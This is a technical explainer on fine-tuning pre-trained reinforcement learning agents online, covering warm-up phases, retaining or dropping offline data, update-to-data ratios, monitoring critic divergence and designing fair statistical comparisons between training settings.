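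### How fine-tuning ruins a good start

An agent that trains on a fixed dataset cannot correct overestimates by trying the actions, so many offline methods make the critic pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the TD loss:

α × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the dataset's actions)

Minimizing this penalty lowers the critic's values for actions the policy favours and raises them for actions in the dataset. This keeps the policy close to the data but can leave the critic's estimates far below the true returns.

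Nakamoto and colleagues traced one failure to these low estimates. On a pick-and-place task with a robot arm, their CQL agent lost its pre-trained ability as soon as online training began and recovered only as its Q-values rose to the correct range. For example, if a good action is worth 10 but the critic rates it at 2, the agent may try a bad action worth 4. New data then raises the bad action's estimate to 4, and the actor switches to it because it now looks better than the good one.

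Their remedy, Cal-QL, limits how far the penalty can lower Q-values. It replaces the Q-value of the policy's action in the penalty with the larger of that Q-value and the return of the policy that collected the data. If that return is 5, the penalty stops pushing the good action's value down once it reaches 5, and the bad action no longer looks better. On 11 tasks, fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90 and CQL's from 42 to 71.

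Those agents kept training on the old dataset while they collected new data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, stopped using the dataset after pre-training. Training on a large old dataset is slow, and they found that it also limited later improvement. But existing methods performed worse without it. On a task where a simulated arm does four jobs in a kitchen, the success rates of CQL and of IQL, another offline method, fell to nearly zero and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate also fell and then recovered, but it struggled to exceed its starting level.

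Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways a pre-trained policy can get worse. Unlearning is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the agent may recover. Forgetting is damage so severe that further online training can hardly restore the original ability. They argue that some unlearning may be unavoidable, because in a task with a sudden reward a small change in an action can turn success into failure.

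To find the cause, they fine-tuned Cal-QL with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each batch drawn from the pre-training data. The less of this data they kept, the more the critic's values and TD errors on it diverged. The TD error on new data stayed small in every case, so monitoring only the new data would not have revealed the problem.

Values on new data also fell too low, a process Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral. During the first online episodes, the agent reaches states and actions that the dataset did not cover, and the pessimistic critic gives them low values. These values enter the TD targets, and each update passes the underestimation back to earlier states.

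A chain of four states, A to D, shows how one low estimate spreads. The chain ends with a reward of 10 and there is no discounting, so every state is worth 10. The critic values A, B and C correctly, but in D the policy picks an action that is not in the dataset, and the critic values that action at 2. Each sweep updates every state once, using the values from before the sweep.

| Sweep | A | B | C | D |
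|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The error moves back one state per sweep and then disappears, because the last transition contains the real reward. This recovery can fail if the first online episodes don't reach the reward, because then nothing in the buffer corrects D. It can also fail because a real actor changes during the sweeps, abandoning actions whose values have just dropped for others that may be just as unfamiliar and have low values too. An agent that keeps the conservative penalty also keeps pushing down the values of unseen actions. The policy may have lost its skill by the time the critic's estimates recover.

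### The Warm-start RL algorithm

Warm-start RL, Zhou and colleagues' method, lets the pre-trained policy fill the buffer before any update takes place.

1. Train a policy and critics on the old dataset with an offline method, usually Cal-QL. Copy their weights and the optimizer's running averages into the online agent, and discard the dataset.
2. Run the frozen policy for 5,000 environment steps and store every transition. This is the warm-up phase.
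3. After each later step, make four rounds of critic updates on batches of 256 transitions from the new buffer. The agent trains ten critics on REDQ's targets.
4. Update the actor once, on the four batches together.

The online algorithm is ordinary SAC with layer normalization, no pessimistic penalty and an update-to-data ratio of 4. On AntMaze, the targets instead use the largest of the ten critics' estimates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a need for more optimism there.

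Most of the data in the early batches comes from the warm-up. After n further steps, warm-up data makes up 5,000/(5,000 + n) of the buffer. This share falls to half after 5,000 steps, when the agent has made 20,000 rounds of critic updates, and to a tenth after 45,000 steps.

Zhou and colleagues compared methods on seven tasks from AntMaze, the kitchen and a simulated five-fingered hand, without giving any method the old data. Overall, Warm-start RL learned faster than the alternatives and reached higher scores. CQL, IQL and Cal-QL failed. Jump-Start RL, Uchendu and colleagues' method, which lets the old policy act first in some episodes, came closest. It matched Warm-start RL on the hand tasks but did much worse in the mazes and the kitchen. Warm-start RL also learned at least as fast as methods that kept the whole dataset, even when those methods used an update-to-data ratio of 4 and ten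 critics.

Its performance still dips after the warm-up, but the agent recovers much sooner than CQL or Cal-QL. Zhou and colleagues compared the action probabilities of the original and fine-tuned policies and found that they drifted apart on states from the old dataset but stayed close on states the agent was visiting online. The agent had therefore lost skills that the new task did not need, such as crossing distant parts of a maze, but kept most of those it did, which may explain its faster recovery.

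### What each part of the method contributes

Zhou and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No warm-up | Worse or much more variable on three tasks |
| 5,000 random transitions from the old dataset instead of a warm-up | Similar on hand tasks, slightly worse in the kitchen, much worse in mazes |
| Warm-up with random actions | Hardly better than no warm-up on two kitchen tasks |
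| Warm-up of 1,000 steps | Sometimes unstable or worse in the end |
| Warm-up of 20,000 steps | Slower improvement on one kitchen task |
| Whole old dataset kept in the buffer | No gain on average, and slightly slower later |
| Policy starts from random weights | Much worse in the kitchen |
| Critic starts from random weights | Slower in mazes, little difference elsewhere |
| Policy frozen for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trains | Performance still dips once the policy is released |
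| Cal-QL instead of SAC for the online phase | Much slower |

The test with random actions rules out the simplest explanation, that the warm-up only avoids making many updates on very little data. Chen and colleagues had collected 5,000 random steps before training REDQ for that purpose, but random actions were not enough here. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the warm-up does not work by preventing early overfitting. The quantity of data may still matter, since a warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes unstable.

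The tests with old transitions and random actions both suggest that the data's relevance matters. Data from the frozen policy covers the states that the agent will visit next, with actions whose values the critic already estimates fairly well. In a maze, randomly chosen old transitions come from all over the map, and most of them contain little information about the route to a particular goal.

Freezing the policy for longer did not prevent the dip, which suggests that an actor following a temporarily wrong critic is not the only cause. Zhou and colleagues expected this, since the policy must eventually adjust to new states and to a changed critic.

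The critic's weights mattered most in the mazes, where the old data covers much more of the environment than in the hand and kitchen tasks. The pre-training method made little difference, as critics from CQL, IQL and Cal-QL did about equally well in the kitchen. But pre-training must work to some extent. On a task where the hand must move a ball to a target, pre-training scored about 0, and Warm-start RL learned nothing.

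### Inserting a peg in 18 minutes

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on a physical Franka arm, which had to turn a plastic block and insert its pegs into matching holes. The arm acted ten times a second, using images from two cameras on its wrist. The reward came from a classifier that detected whether the block was in place.

The old dataset had about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality. It came from the buffer of an earlier online run, which had started from 20 demonstrations and included human corrections. Cal-QL trained on it for 40,000 updates. Warm-start RL then collected 5,000 warm-up steps in 11 minutes and trained for about 3,000 more steps in 7 minutes.

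The comparison was with SERL, a software suite for training physical robots. According to *SERL* (2024), its algorithm makes several updates per step, uses layer normalization, and draws half of each batch from prior data. In this test it started from random weights, with the same prior dataset in its buffer.

| Agent | Successful insertions, out of 20 starting positions |
|---|---|
| Cal-QL before fine-tuning | 13 |
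| Warm-start RL after 18 minutes | 20 |
| SERL after 50 minutes | 0 |

The improvement from 13 to 20 successes in 20 trials is unlikely to come from chance variation between trials. It is harder to say how much the improvement would vary between training runs, because Zhou and colleagues report only one success count for each method.

SERL scored zero when tested at 50 minutes. The arm often stopped in unfamiliar positions or hovered over the frame without trying to insert the block. But Zhou and colleagues note that SERL takes over an hour to solve this task without human corrections, so the test came before it would normally succeed. The experiment shows that fine-tuning saved a great deal of robot time on this task, but not that learning from scratch would have failed.

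### Using the old data without pre-training

SERL builds on RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), a method from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) designed to use an old dataset without pre-training. An RLPD agent starts from random weights. For each update, it draws 128 transitions from its own experience and 128 from the old dataset, and trains ten critics with layer normalization on the combined batch. It updates the critics 20 times and the actor once per step.

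RLPD has no pre-training phase, so it uses a high update-to-data ratio to spread the rewards in the old data through the critic quickly. Over 300,000 steps with an old dataset of a million transitions, the agent samples each old transition about 768 times on average.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 tasks with ten seeds each. It matched or beat the best earlier method in each group of tasks, including methods that pre-trained first. On a task where a hand must open a door, it scored 2.5 times as high as the best earlier result. It reached the level of the pre-trained methods after roughly 10,000 steps, so their early advantage was brief. The old data need not be good, since the maze datasets contain no efficient routes to the goal.

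Half-and-half sampling worked better than loading the old data into the buffer. With a large dataset of mediocre running data, the loaded buffer helped early on but hurt performance later, probably because too few of its samples came from the current policy. Layer normalization mattered most when old data was scarce. When Ball and colleagues cut the hand datasets to 22 expert demonstrations, RLPD beat earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of the tasks.

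Taking the minimum over two critics helps SAC on many running tasks, but it hurt RLPD in the largest mazes. Using one randomly chosen critic restored RLPD's performance. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend testing this choice first on any new task.

Zhou and colleagues later found that Warm-start RL learned faster than RLPD on their tasks, even though RLPD kept the old data. Their result and that of Ball and colleagues can both be right, because starting from pre-trained weights helps only if the weights are good, and the methods available to Ball and colleagues made poor use of theirs.

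### Letting the old policy go first

Jump-Start RL needs an old policy but not old data or an old critic. In each episode, the old policy, called the guide, acts for the first h steps, and the learning policy acts for the rest. At first h covers almost the whole task, so the learning policy practises only the last few steps. Each time the two policies' combined performance passes a threshold, h shrinks, until the learning policy acts alone.

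On the ten-state chain, the guide would take the agent to the ninth or tenth state, and the learner would have to find the reward from there. The learner then always starts near states it can already handle, and each stage adds only a few new steps. The guide can be any program that picks actions, including a hand-written script.

Uchendu and colleagues combined the method with IQL and varied the amount of offline data. The table gives scores out of 100 on a medium-sized maze after a million online steps.

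| Offline transitions | IQL | IQL with Jump-Start RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| 100,000 | 32.8 | 86.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.8 | 91.1 |

The method helps when demonstrations are scarce but not when they are plentiful. On a simulated task in which an arm must grasp any object using images as input, a Q-learning agent with 20 demonstrations never succeeded, but the same agent with a guide succeeded 91% of the time. With 20,000 demonstrations, both succeeded more than 90% of the time.

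Choosing h at random for each episode worked nearly as well as shrinking it gradually, though learning was slower at first. So most of the benefit seems to come from the states the guide reaches rather than the order in which the learner meets them. A bad guide can do harm. In a small maze, for example, a guide that stands still would leave the learner with nothing to practise until the early stages were over.

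Warm-start RL uses the old policy for a single block of 5,000 steps and then trains it. Jump-Start RL keeps the old policy unchanged and uses it as a guide throughout the early part of training. Jump-Start RL is therefore more suitable when the old policy is a script or a network that the online algorithm cannot update.

### Which to protect, the policy or the dataset

In these experiments, the old data is sometimes dispensable and sometimes essential. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the difference by comparing the average return in the old dataset with the return of the pre-trained policy. It recommends protecting whichever has the higher return.

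The test of this rule combined 21 datasets with three pre-training methods, for 63 settings with ten seeds each. The policy and the dataset counted as different only if their returns differed by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. Two methods protected the policy, one with a warm-up of 5,000 steps and the other with the offline method's own penalty. Two others protected the dataset by drawing half of each batch from it, with or without first resetting the network. The comparison in each setting was between the better method of each kind.

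| Outcome after 500,000 steps | Policy better than dataset | About equal | Policy worse than dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy won | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Protecting the dataset won | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule correctly predicted 45 of the 63 outcomes and predicted the opposite of what happened in only three. Always guessing the most common outcome would have been right 27 times. A margin of 0.1 lowers the number of correct predictions to 37, but opposite predictions stay rare.

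Two tasks show the extremes. In a large maze, about 10% of the trajectories in the old data succeeded, while Cal-QL's policy succeeded about 25% of the time and the policy from ReBRAC, another offline method, about 35%, so either policy was more useful than the data. On the ball-moving task, every trajectory in the dataset succeeded, but the pre-trained policies almost never did. Their failure explains why RLPD beat Warm-start RL by a wide margin there, and why Zhou and colleagues saw their method fail on the same task.

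Whether the pre-trained policy or its data is more valuable can depend on the training method, even for a single dataset. Plain imitation of the same maze data gave a policy that never succeeded, so in that case the data was more valuable. One kitchen dataset has an average return of 0.59. Cal-QL trained on it gave a policy that scored 0.76, which is worth preserving, while plain imitation gave one that scored only 0.22.

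When the pre-trained policy is better than the dataset, a warm-up usually protects it well enough. The warm-up beat the offline penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty prevented more of the early drop in performance but slowed later improvement, and it did better only when the policy was already near-optimal. When the dataset is better, resetting the network before fine-tuning helped in 13 of 23 settings, even though this erased everything learned in pre-training. A poor pre-trained network may have lost some plasticity while learning little.

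When the two are about equal, plain fine-tuning, which protects neither, may be good enough. In those eight settings, it improved on the starting point by 0.52 after 500,000 steps, compared with 0.50 for a warm-up and 0.64 for old data. These differences are too small to show which method is better, because the spread across settings was around 0.4.

Q-values can diverge when the agent drops a good dataset. Li, Ni and colleagues tracked the TD loss on the old data during fine-tuning with a warm-up. In an example where the dataset was better than the policy, the loss rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and the Q-values diverged. In an example where the policy was better, the loss peaked near 100 and the Q-values did not diverge.

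The warm-up phase of Warm-start RL measures the frozen policy's return without extra environment steps, which can then be compared with the average return of the old dataset. Kitchen episodes last 280 steps, so 5,000 steps give about 18 episodes, enough to tell a return of 0.76 from 0.22 but not from 0.7. It therefore makes sense to keep the old dataset, or at least its average return, until the warm-up is over.

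### Freezing a policy that imitates

Warm-start RL protects the critic from bad targets. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) describes a second failure, in the actor, that affects agents whose policies keep imitating data while they learn. The paper studies flow policies, which start from random noise and move it in small steps towards an action. Such a policy can represent several separate good actions in one state. SAC's usual policy has a single peak, so if half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to imitate them may drive straight into it.

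In the methods tested, a flow policy learns to imitate the dataset, and the critic then either chooses among its proposed actions or trains a second, faster policy that stays near them. Imitation keeps the agent close to good behaviour while the old data is available. Once that data is gone, the flow policy imitates the agent's own recent actions. Its proposed actions become less varied, the agent collects narrower data, and the critic can no longer distinguish good states from bad ones.

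The remedy is to freeze the flow policy and keep training the rest. Across 35 simulated tasks with three seeds each, this consistently improved fine-tuning without old data for three methods. For a method called FQL, it raised the success rate from 0 to 98% on a task with two cubes and from 0 to 30% on a task in which a four-legged robot dribbles a ball. Making the imitation term ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse, and neither did clearing the optimizer's averages.

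For these policies, a 25,000-step warm-up with the pre-trained agent prevented total failure when imitation continued, but freezing still gave much better results.

Freezing also has limits. FQL collapsed when its fast policy lost its link to the frozen one. Agents with a single-peaked policy fell to zero whether or not imitation continued. This seems to conflict with Warm-start RL's success with SAC, but the two results come from different tasks and online algorithms, and no experiment shows which difference matters. The size of the gain over agents that never stop imitating is also uncertain. Those agents reached 40% on the cube task in a test of when to stop imitating, but 0% in other experiments in the same paper.

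### How much the high ratio adds

Zhou and colleagues argue that a high update-to-data ratio suits online training that starts from a pre-trained policy. The critic's values start on the wrong scale, and the warm-up supplies data near good behaviour for correcting them. More updates per environment step speed up the correction. At a ratio of 4, for example, the target networks make half of the adjustment to a change in the critic in about 35 environment steps, a quarter of the number needed at a ratio of 1.

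The same speed hurts the agent if the buffer holds the wrong data, because low targets then spread faster too. This may be why the warm-up seems to matter more at high ratios. Li, Ni and colleagues ran all their fine-tuning at a ratio of 1, and where the policy was better than the dataset, a warm-up barely changed the average gain after 500,000 steps (0.47 with it, 0.43 without). Zhou and colleagues found the warm-up critical at a ratio of 4. However, they showed this on only three tasks, and the two papers also differ in batch size and other settings, so the link to the ratio is a guess.

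There is little direct evidence that a high ratio helps. A high ratio is clearly not sufficient, because SAC at a ratio of 4 without pre-trained weights failed completely on tasks that need a lot of exploration. It also cannot explain Warm-start RL's lead, since Jump-Start RL, RLPD and versions of the other baselines ran at high ratios too. Zhou and colleagues found that a ratio of 20 was only slightly better than 4, both for Warm-start RL and for RLPD. They did not test ratios below 4, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of a high ratio.

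Nakamoto and colleagues compared update-to-data ratios of 20 and 1 when fine-tuning Cal-QL, and 20 worked better. But at 20, Cal-QL overfitted until they added an ensemble and layer normalization, so the gain may come partly from the better critic. The comparison used three seeds and kept the offline data. Pre-trained Cal-QL also beat RLPD at a ratio of 20, which is clearer evidence for pre-training than for the high ratio.

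RLPD provides a cleaner test, although without pre-training. Ball and colleagues found that raising the ratio to 10 greatly improved sample efficiency on a task in which a two-legged body learns to run from images. This result comes from only one task, and an agent that must learn everything from old data has more to gain from extra updates than one whose critic has already trained on that data.

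A ratio of 4 is therefore a reasonable starting point for fine-tuning, since a ratio of 20 needs five times as many critic updates for a slight gain. It is still unclear whether 4 is better than 1, because Warm-start RL has not been tested at ratios of 1 and 2 with the same warm-up, critics and batch size.

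## Monitoring a run and testing whether the higher ratio helped

Finding out whether a ratio of 4 beats a ratio of 1 on a new task requires running both. An engineer cannot tell what went wrong from a falling return alone, and two learning curves from a few seeds each can differ by chance. The engineer therefore needs a few extra measurements from each run and a comparison that does not favour either ratio.

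### What to log

- **Mean and maximum |Q| over the training batch.** The mean can hide a few runaway estimates. If 255 transitions in a batch have Q-values of 50 and one has 10,000, the mean is 89, which looks normal on a task whose true values cannot exceed 100.
- **Critic loss**, on a logarithmic scale like |Q|.
- **TD error on held-out transitions**, plotted next to the TD error on training transitions.
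- **Effective rank and the share of dormant units** in the critic's last hidden layer, measured on a fixed set of transitions. Bu and colleagues used 2,048 held-out state-action pairs and took a reading every 1,000 environment steps in most runs.
- **Return from separate evaluation episodes.** Bordne and Biedenkapp averaged five episodes in a copy of the environment with its own random seed. Recording the discounted return as well allows a direct comparison with the critic's estimates.

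The trainer already computes |Q| and the critic loss at every update, so logging them adds almost no computation. The table lists common patterns with the causes and remedies that the experiments in earlier sections support best.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values climb past the largest possible return, and the critic loss climbs with them | Value divergence | Normalize the critic's layers or features |
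| Q-values stay bounded but lie well above the discounted returns the policy earns | Overestimation | Layer normalization, then REDQ's targets |
| Q-values lie well below those returns | Too much pessimism | Average the critics instead of taking their minimum |
| Training TD error falls while held-out TD error rises | Overfitting | Halve the batch, then enlarge the critic |
| Return stalls and effective rank falls, but Q-values look normal | Plasticity loss | Reset the networks and keep the buffer |
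| Most units are dormant, but return still rises | Possibly no urgent problem | Continue, and compare with a run that uses resets |
| Return drops at regular intervals and recovers | Scheduled resets | Reset less often, and do not score the agent just after a reset |
| Return collapses at the start of fine-tuning | Poor targets from the pre-trained critic | A warm-up phase, or keeping the old data |
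| Return, Q-values and TD errors all stay near zero | The agent has not found a reward | Better exploration or demonstrations, not more updates |

It makes sense to check the Q-values first, because exploding values can produce several of the other symptoms.

### Early growth of |Q| as a warning

Bu and colleagues tested which measurements predict an explosion. They used 612 training records, mostly of SAC and some of TD3, on five simulated tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid). At least 67 of the records repeat or continue other runs, leaving at most 545 distinct runs. The SAC runs used update-to-data ratios from 2 to 16. The actor and critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units without normalization, and the batch size was also 2,048.

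A guard ended a run as soon as the critic loss exceeded 10⁸, the mean |Q| exceeded 10⁶, or either became non-finite. In 155 of the 157 runs the guard ended, the loss reached its limit first, usually while |Q| was around 10⁵. The table gives the number of SAC runs the guard ended within 30,000 environment steps.

| Ratio | Walker2d | Ant | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
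| 2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 4 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 16 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 10 |

In longer runs of 80,000 steps at a ratio of 4, the guard ended 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant, although the runs on each task differed only in their random seeds. These runs can be used to test whether early measurements predict which ones will explode.

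The early-growth signal is the slope of a straight line fitted to log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000, the first 10,000 steps after training began. For example, if |Q| grows exponentially from 20 to 1,000 over that window, log₁₀|Q| rises from 1.3 to 3.0, a slope of 0.17 per 1,000 steps.

Bu and colleagues scored each signal by its AUC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen run that later exploded had a higher signal than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They made the prediction for each run by fitting to all the other runs of the same task.

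| Measurement at step 15,000 | AUC, Walker2d | AUC, Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Early-growth signal | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Level of log₁₀\|Q\| | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fall in effective rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The low scores for dormant units do not mean that dormancy protects a critic, because fitting on all the other runs pushes the AUC of an uninformative signal below 0.5. Without fitting, the AUC for dormant units was 0.53 on Walker2d and 0.43 on Ant. On Walker2d, falling rank predicted explosions about as well as growing |Q|, but measuring rank takes an extra batch and a matrix decomposition. The level of |Q| at step 15,000 predicted explosions as well as its slope did because runs with the same settings started from similar values, so a single reading of |Q| may be enough.

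The warning comes well before a run explodes. No run on either task exploded before step 33,000, and in a typical Walker2d run that later exploded, |Q| still had to grow 122-fold after step 15,000. Predictions were best for the runs that exploded first. On Walker2d, the AUC was 0.96 for explosions by step 40,000, though only three runs exploded that early, and it fell to 0.78 for explosions by step 80,000.

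The signal is better at ranking runs than at predicting when they will explode. In the single-weight example of divergence, growth by a constant factor per update would make log₁₀|Q| a straight line. In real critics, log₁₀|Q| rose more slowly as it got larger, so extending the early line predicted the explosion a median of 32,000 steps too early on Walker2d.

### What stopping early saves

Bu and colleagues turned the signal into a rule that ended a run at step 15,000 if its early growth exceeded a threshold. On Walker2d, the threshold was a slope of 0.164 per 1,000 steps, or about 44-fold growth over the window. They chose the threshold on seven eighths of the seeds, tested it on the remaining eighth, and repeated this until they had tested every seed.

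The rule ended 22 of the 31 Walker2d runs that would have exploded, missed nine, and wrongly ended six others. The correct stops saved 924,000 environment steps. The six wrong stops lost 480,000, counting each as a full run of 80,000 steps. The net saving of 444,000 steps is 9.9% of the 4.5 million the runs used. A perfect forecast would have saved 31%. The rule also saved computation on 21 new Walker2d seeds, with the threshold fixed in advance.

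For most projects, finding the threshold would use more steps than it saves. The 64 calibration runs used 4.5 million steps, and a calibrated threshold saved about 7,700 steps per later run, so it would take 584 more runs with the same settings to recover the steps spent on calibration. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it by 5% turned the saving on Walker2d into a loss, and using Ant's threshold there would have ended 57 of the 64 runs.

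The accounting also treats exploding runs as worthless, although they had learned as well as the others before they exploded. The runs that the rule ended had a median best return of 454, against 444 for the runs it left alone, and all of them reached their best return after step 15,000. An engineer who saves the best policy from each run would therefore lose good policies by stopping early. A better use of the warning is to change the critic's settings before starting more runs.

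### Layer normalization and the limits of the test

Bu and colleagues tried such a change on Walker2d at a ratio of 4. They ran each of 32 new seeds once with and once without layer normalization in the critics. The guard ended 17 of the 32 runs without normalization and none of the runs with it. Early growth was lower with normalization in 31 of the 32 pairs.

The normalized agents also had lower returns. In the 15 pairs where both runs finished, the median return over the last 10,000 steps was 85 with layer normalization and 252 without. Both figures are far below 4,500, the reference score that Rybkin and colleagues use for Walker2d. The test therefore shows that normalization slowed learning over the first 80,000 steps in this setup, but it does not show that normalization lowers the return of a fully trained agent.

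The experiment was a deliberate stress test. When the same code used two layers of 256 units and a batch of 256, none of 24 Walker2d runs of 40,000 steps exploded at a ratio of 16, whereas all ten runs with the wide networks had. The comparison changed the actor width, critic width and batch size together, so it does not identify which of them matters. For TD3, the signal did no better than chance, and stopping early wasted computation. The window also has to be shorter at higher ratios, because 12 of 14 Walker2d runs at a ratio of 16 exploded by step 15,000.

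The paper's title calls growing |Q| unrecoverable, but the data don't establish this. The guard ended every exploding run, so it is unknown whether any would have recovered. In four Ant runs that the guard did not end, |Q| peaked between 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold without intervention.

Dormant units are also worth monitoring, even though they did not predict explosions. On HalfCheetah at a ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the critics' units were dormant. Resetting the critics every 8,000 steps raised the median return near the end of training from 491 to 877, and returns were higher with resets on all six seeds.

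### Designing a fair comparison

The same care applies to a comparison between ratios, because small choices in the design can produce a gain that does not exist.

1. Keep the architecture, number of critics, replay buffer and actor schedule the same, and include a run at a ratio of 1. A new agent with a larger critic and a higher ratio may owe its whole advantage to the critic.
2. Retune the batch size and learning rate at every ratio, with the same number of settings and seeds for each.
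3. Choose one setting per ratio, then rerun it on seeds that played no part in the choice.
4. Score every run in the same way at the end of training, and count runs that exploded as failures.
5. Report the difference from a ratio of 1 with a confidence interval.
6. Plot the results against environment steps, gradient steps and elapsed time.

The number of actor updates can change the result even when the number of critic updates stays the same. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026), a large study of design choices, varied the two separately. More actor updates destabilized Gaussian policies, the type that SAC normally uses, but improved policies built on the beta distribution. If a comparison changes both schedules at once, the effect of the actor updates can't be separated from that of the critic updates.

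Retuning matters because settings chosen at one ratio favour that ratio, as Rybkin and colleagues found on OpenAI Gym. Leaving the baseline untuned can instead make the higher ratio look better than it is. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues describe a new agent that seemed far better than DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft. DQN was using settings from another task, and the large advantage disappeared when they retuned it.

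*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of agents that learn from fixed datasets, found that hyperparameters caused more variation in scores than random seeds did. Trying more hyperparameter settings helps to find a strong agent, and running more seeds shows how reliable it is, so a limited number of runs has to cover both.

### How picking the best ratio inflates the gain

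Suppose the ratio makes no difference at all. On each of four tasks, every run scores 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 100 between seeds. A researcher runs five seeds at each of three ratios, so each average has a standard error of about 45. The results might look like this:

| Task | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 16 | Best ratio for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 480 | 510 | 520 |
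| B | 460 | 530 | 490 | 530 |
| C | 510 | 450 | 550 | 550 |
| D | 510 | 540 | 450 | 540 |
| Average | 500 | 500 | 500 | 535 |

Every ratio has an average score of 500. If the researcher reports the best ratio for each task, the agent scores 535. This 7% gain over a ratio of 1 comes entirely from noise. Choosing the maximum of several noisy estimates also causes the critic's overestimation.

The next table gives the average size of this false gain, in points, with the same spread between seeds.

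| Ratios compared | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 38 | 19 |
| 5 | 67 | 52 | 26 |
| 10 | 89 | 69 | 34 |

Adding tasks does not remove the false gain. With five ratios and five seeds, the average false gain over ten tasks is 52 points with a standard error of about 14, so it would look statistically convincing. Tuning only the high ratio also produces a false gain. If a researcher tries 20 combinations of batch size and learning rate at a ratio of 8 but only one at a ratio of 1, noise alone adds about 83 points to the high ratio's score.

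Tuning both ratios equally removes much of this bias from the difference between their scores. But if scores vary more at the high ratio, for instance because some runs diverge, picking the best setting inflates that ratio's score more. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this bias. In the example, rerunning the winning ratio for each task would give 500 on average, so the gain would disappear. A gain would remain if some tasks really did benefit from a higher ratio.

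Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage procedure as a starting point, but warn that it can make researchers overconfident. Doing many runs in the second stage measures the chosen setting precisely, but the first stage may have chosen the wrong one. They suggest instead resampling the tuning runs many times, picking the best setting each time, and reporting how much the result varies.

In their tests of SAC under noise, Bordne and Biedenkapp chose the best ratio for each method from its training returns and reported returns from separate evaluation episodes. Luck in the evaluation episodes therefore can't affect the choice of ratio. But a lucky training run still produces a better policy, which raises both returns, so the reported scores are probably still somewhat too high.

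### How many seeds, and which average

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gain relative to the spread between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each ratio needs about

n ≈ 16 × (s/Δ)²

seeds, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, gives examples for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points: 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points and about 99 for a gain of 2. If scores on a robot task vary by 20% of their average, a gain of 30% needs about seven seeds per ratio, and a gain of 10% needs 64. Averaging over ten tasks with similar gains cuts the 64 to about six or seven per task.

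Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

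Rare failures are especially easy to miss. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of DQN runs scored very badly. A set of ten runs would contain no such failure about 60% of the time, and its average would then overstate DQN's performance.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend summarizing results across tasks with the interquartile mean, because one easy game cannot dominate it and it needs fewer runs than the median (*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2021). In a test on 26 Atari games, they took two sets of runs from the same agent and raised the scores in one set by 10%. They needed 100 runs per game to detect that gain reliably with the median.

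They compute confidence intervals by resampling, which for two ratios works as follows.

1. For each task and ratio, draw as many runs as there are seeds, with replacement.
2. Compute the interquartile mean over all tasks for each ratio, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the interval for the difference between the ratios excludes zero, the data support a real difference. Intervals of this kind were reliable with about ten runs per task and too narrow with three. Comparing a separate interval for each ratio is less sensitive, because the two can overlap even when the difference is real. Patterson and colleagues also advise using the same environment seeds for both agents, so that differences in starting states cancel out.

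The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of runs, so it can hide failures at high ratios. Suppose all ten runs at a ratio of 1 score 700, while at a ratio of 8, eight runs score 800 and two diverge and score 0. The higher ratio has the better interquartile mean, 800 to 700, but the worse plain average, 640 to 700. Anyone who cannot tolerate a failed run should also look at the plain average and the number of failures. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a performance profile, a curve of the share of runs above each score, which would show the two failures.

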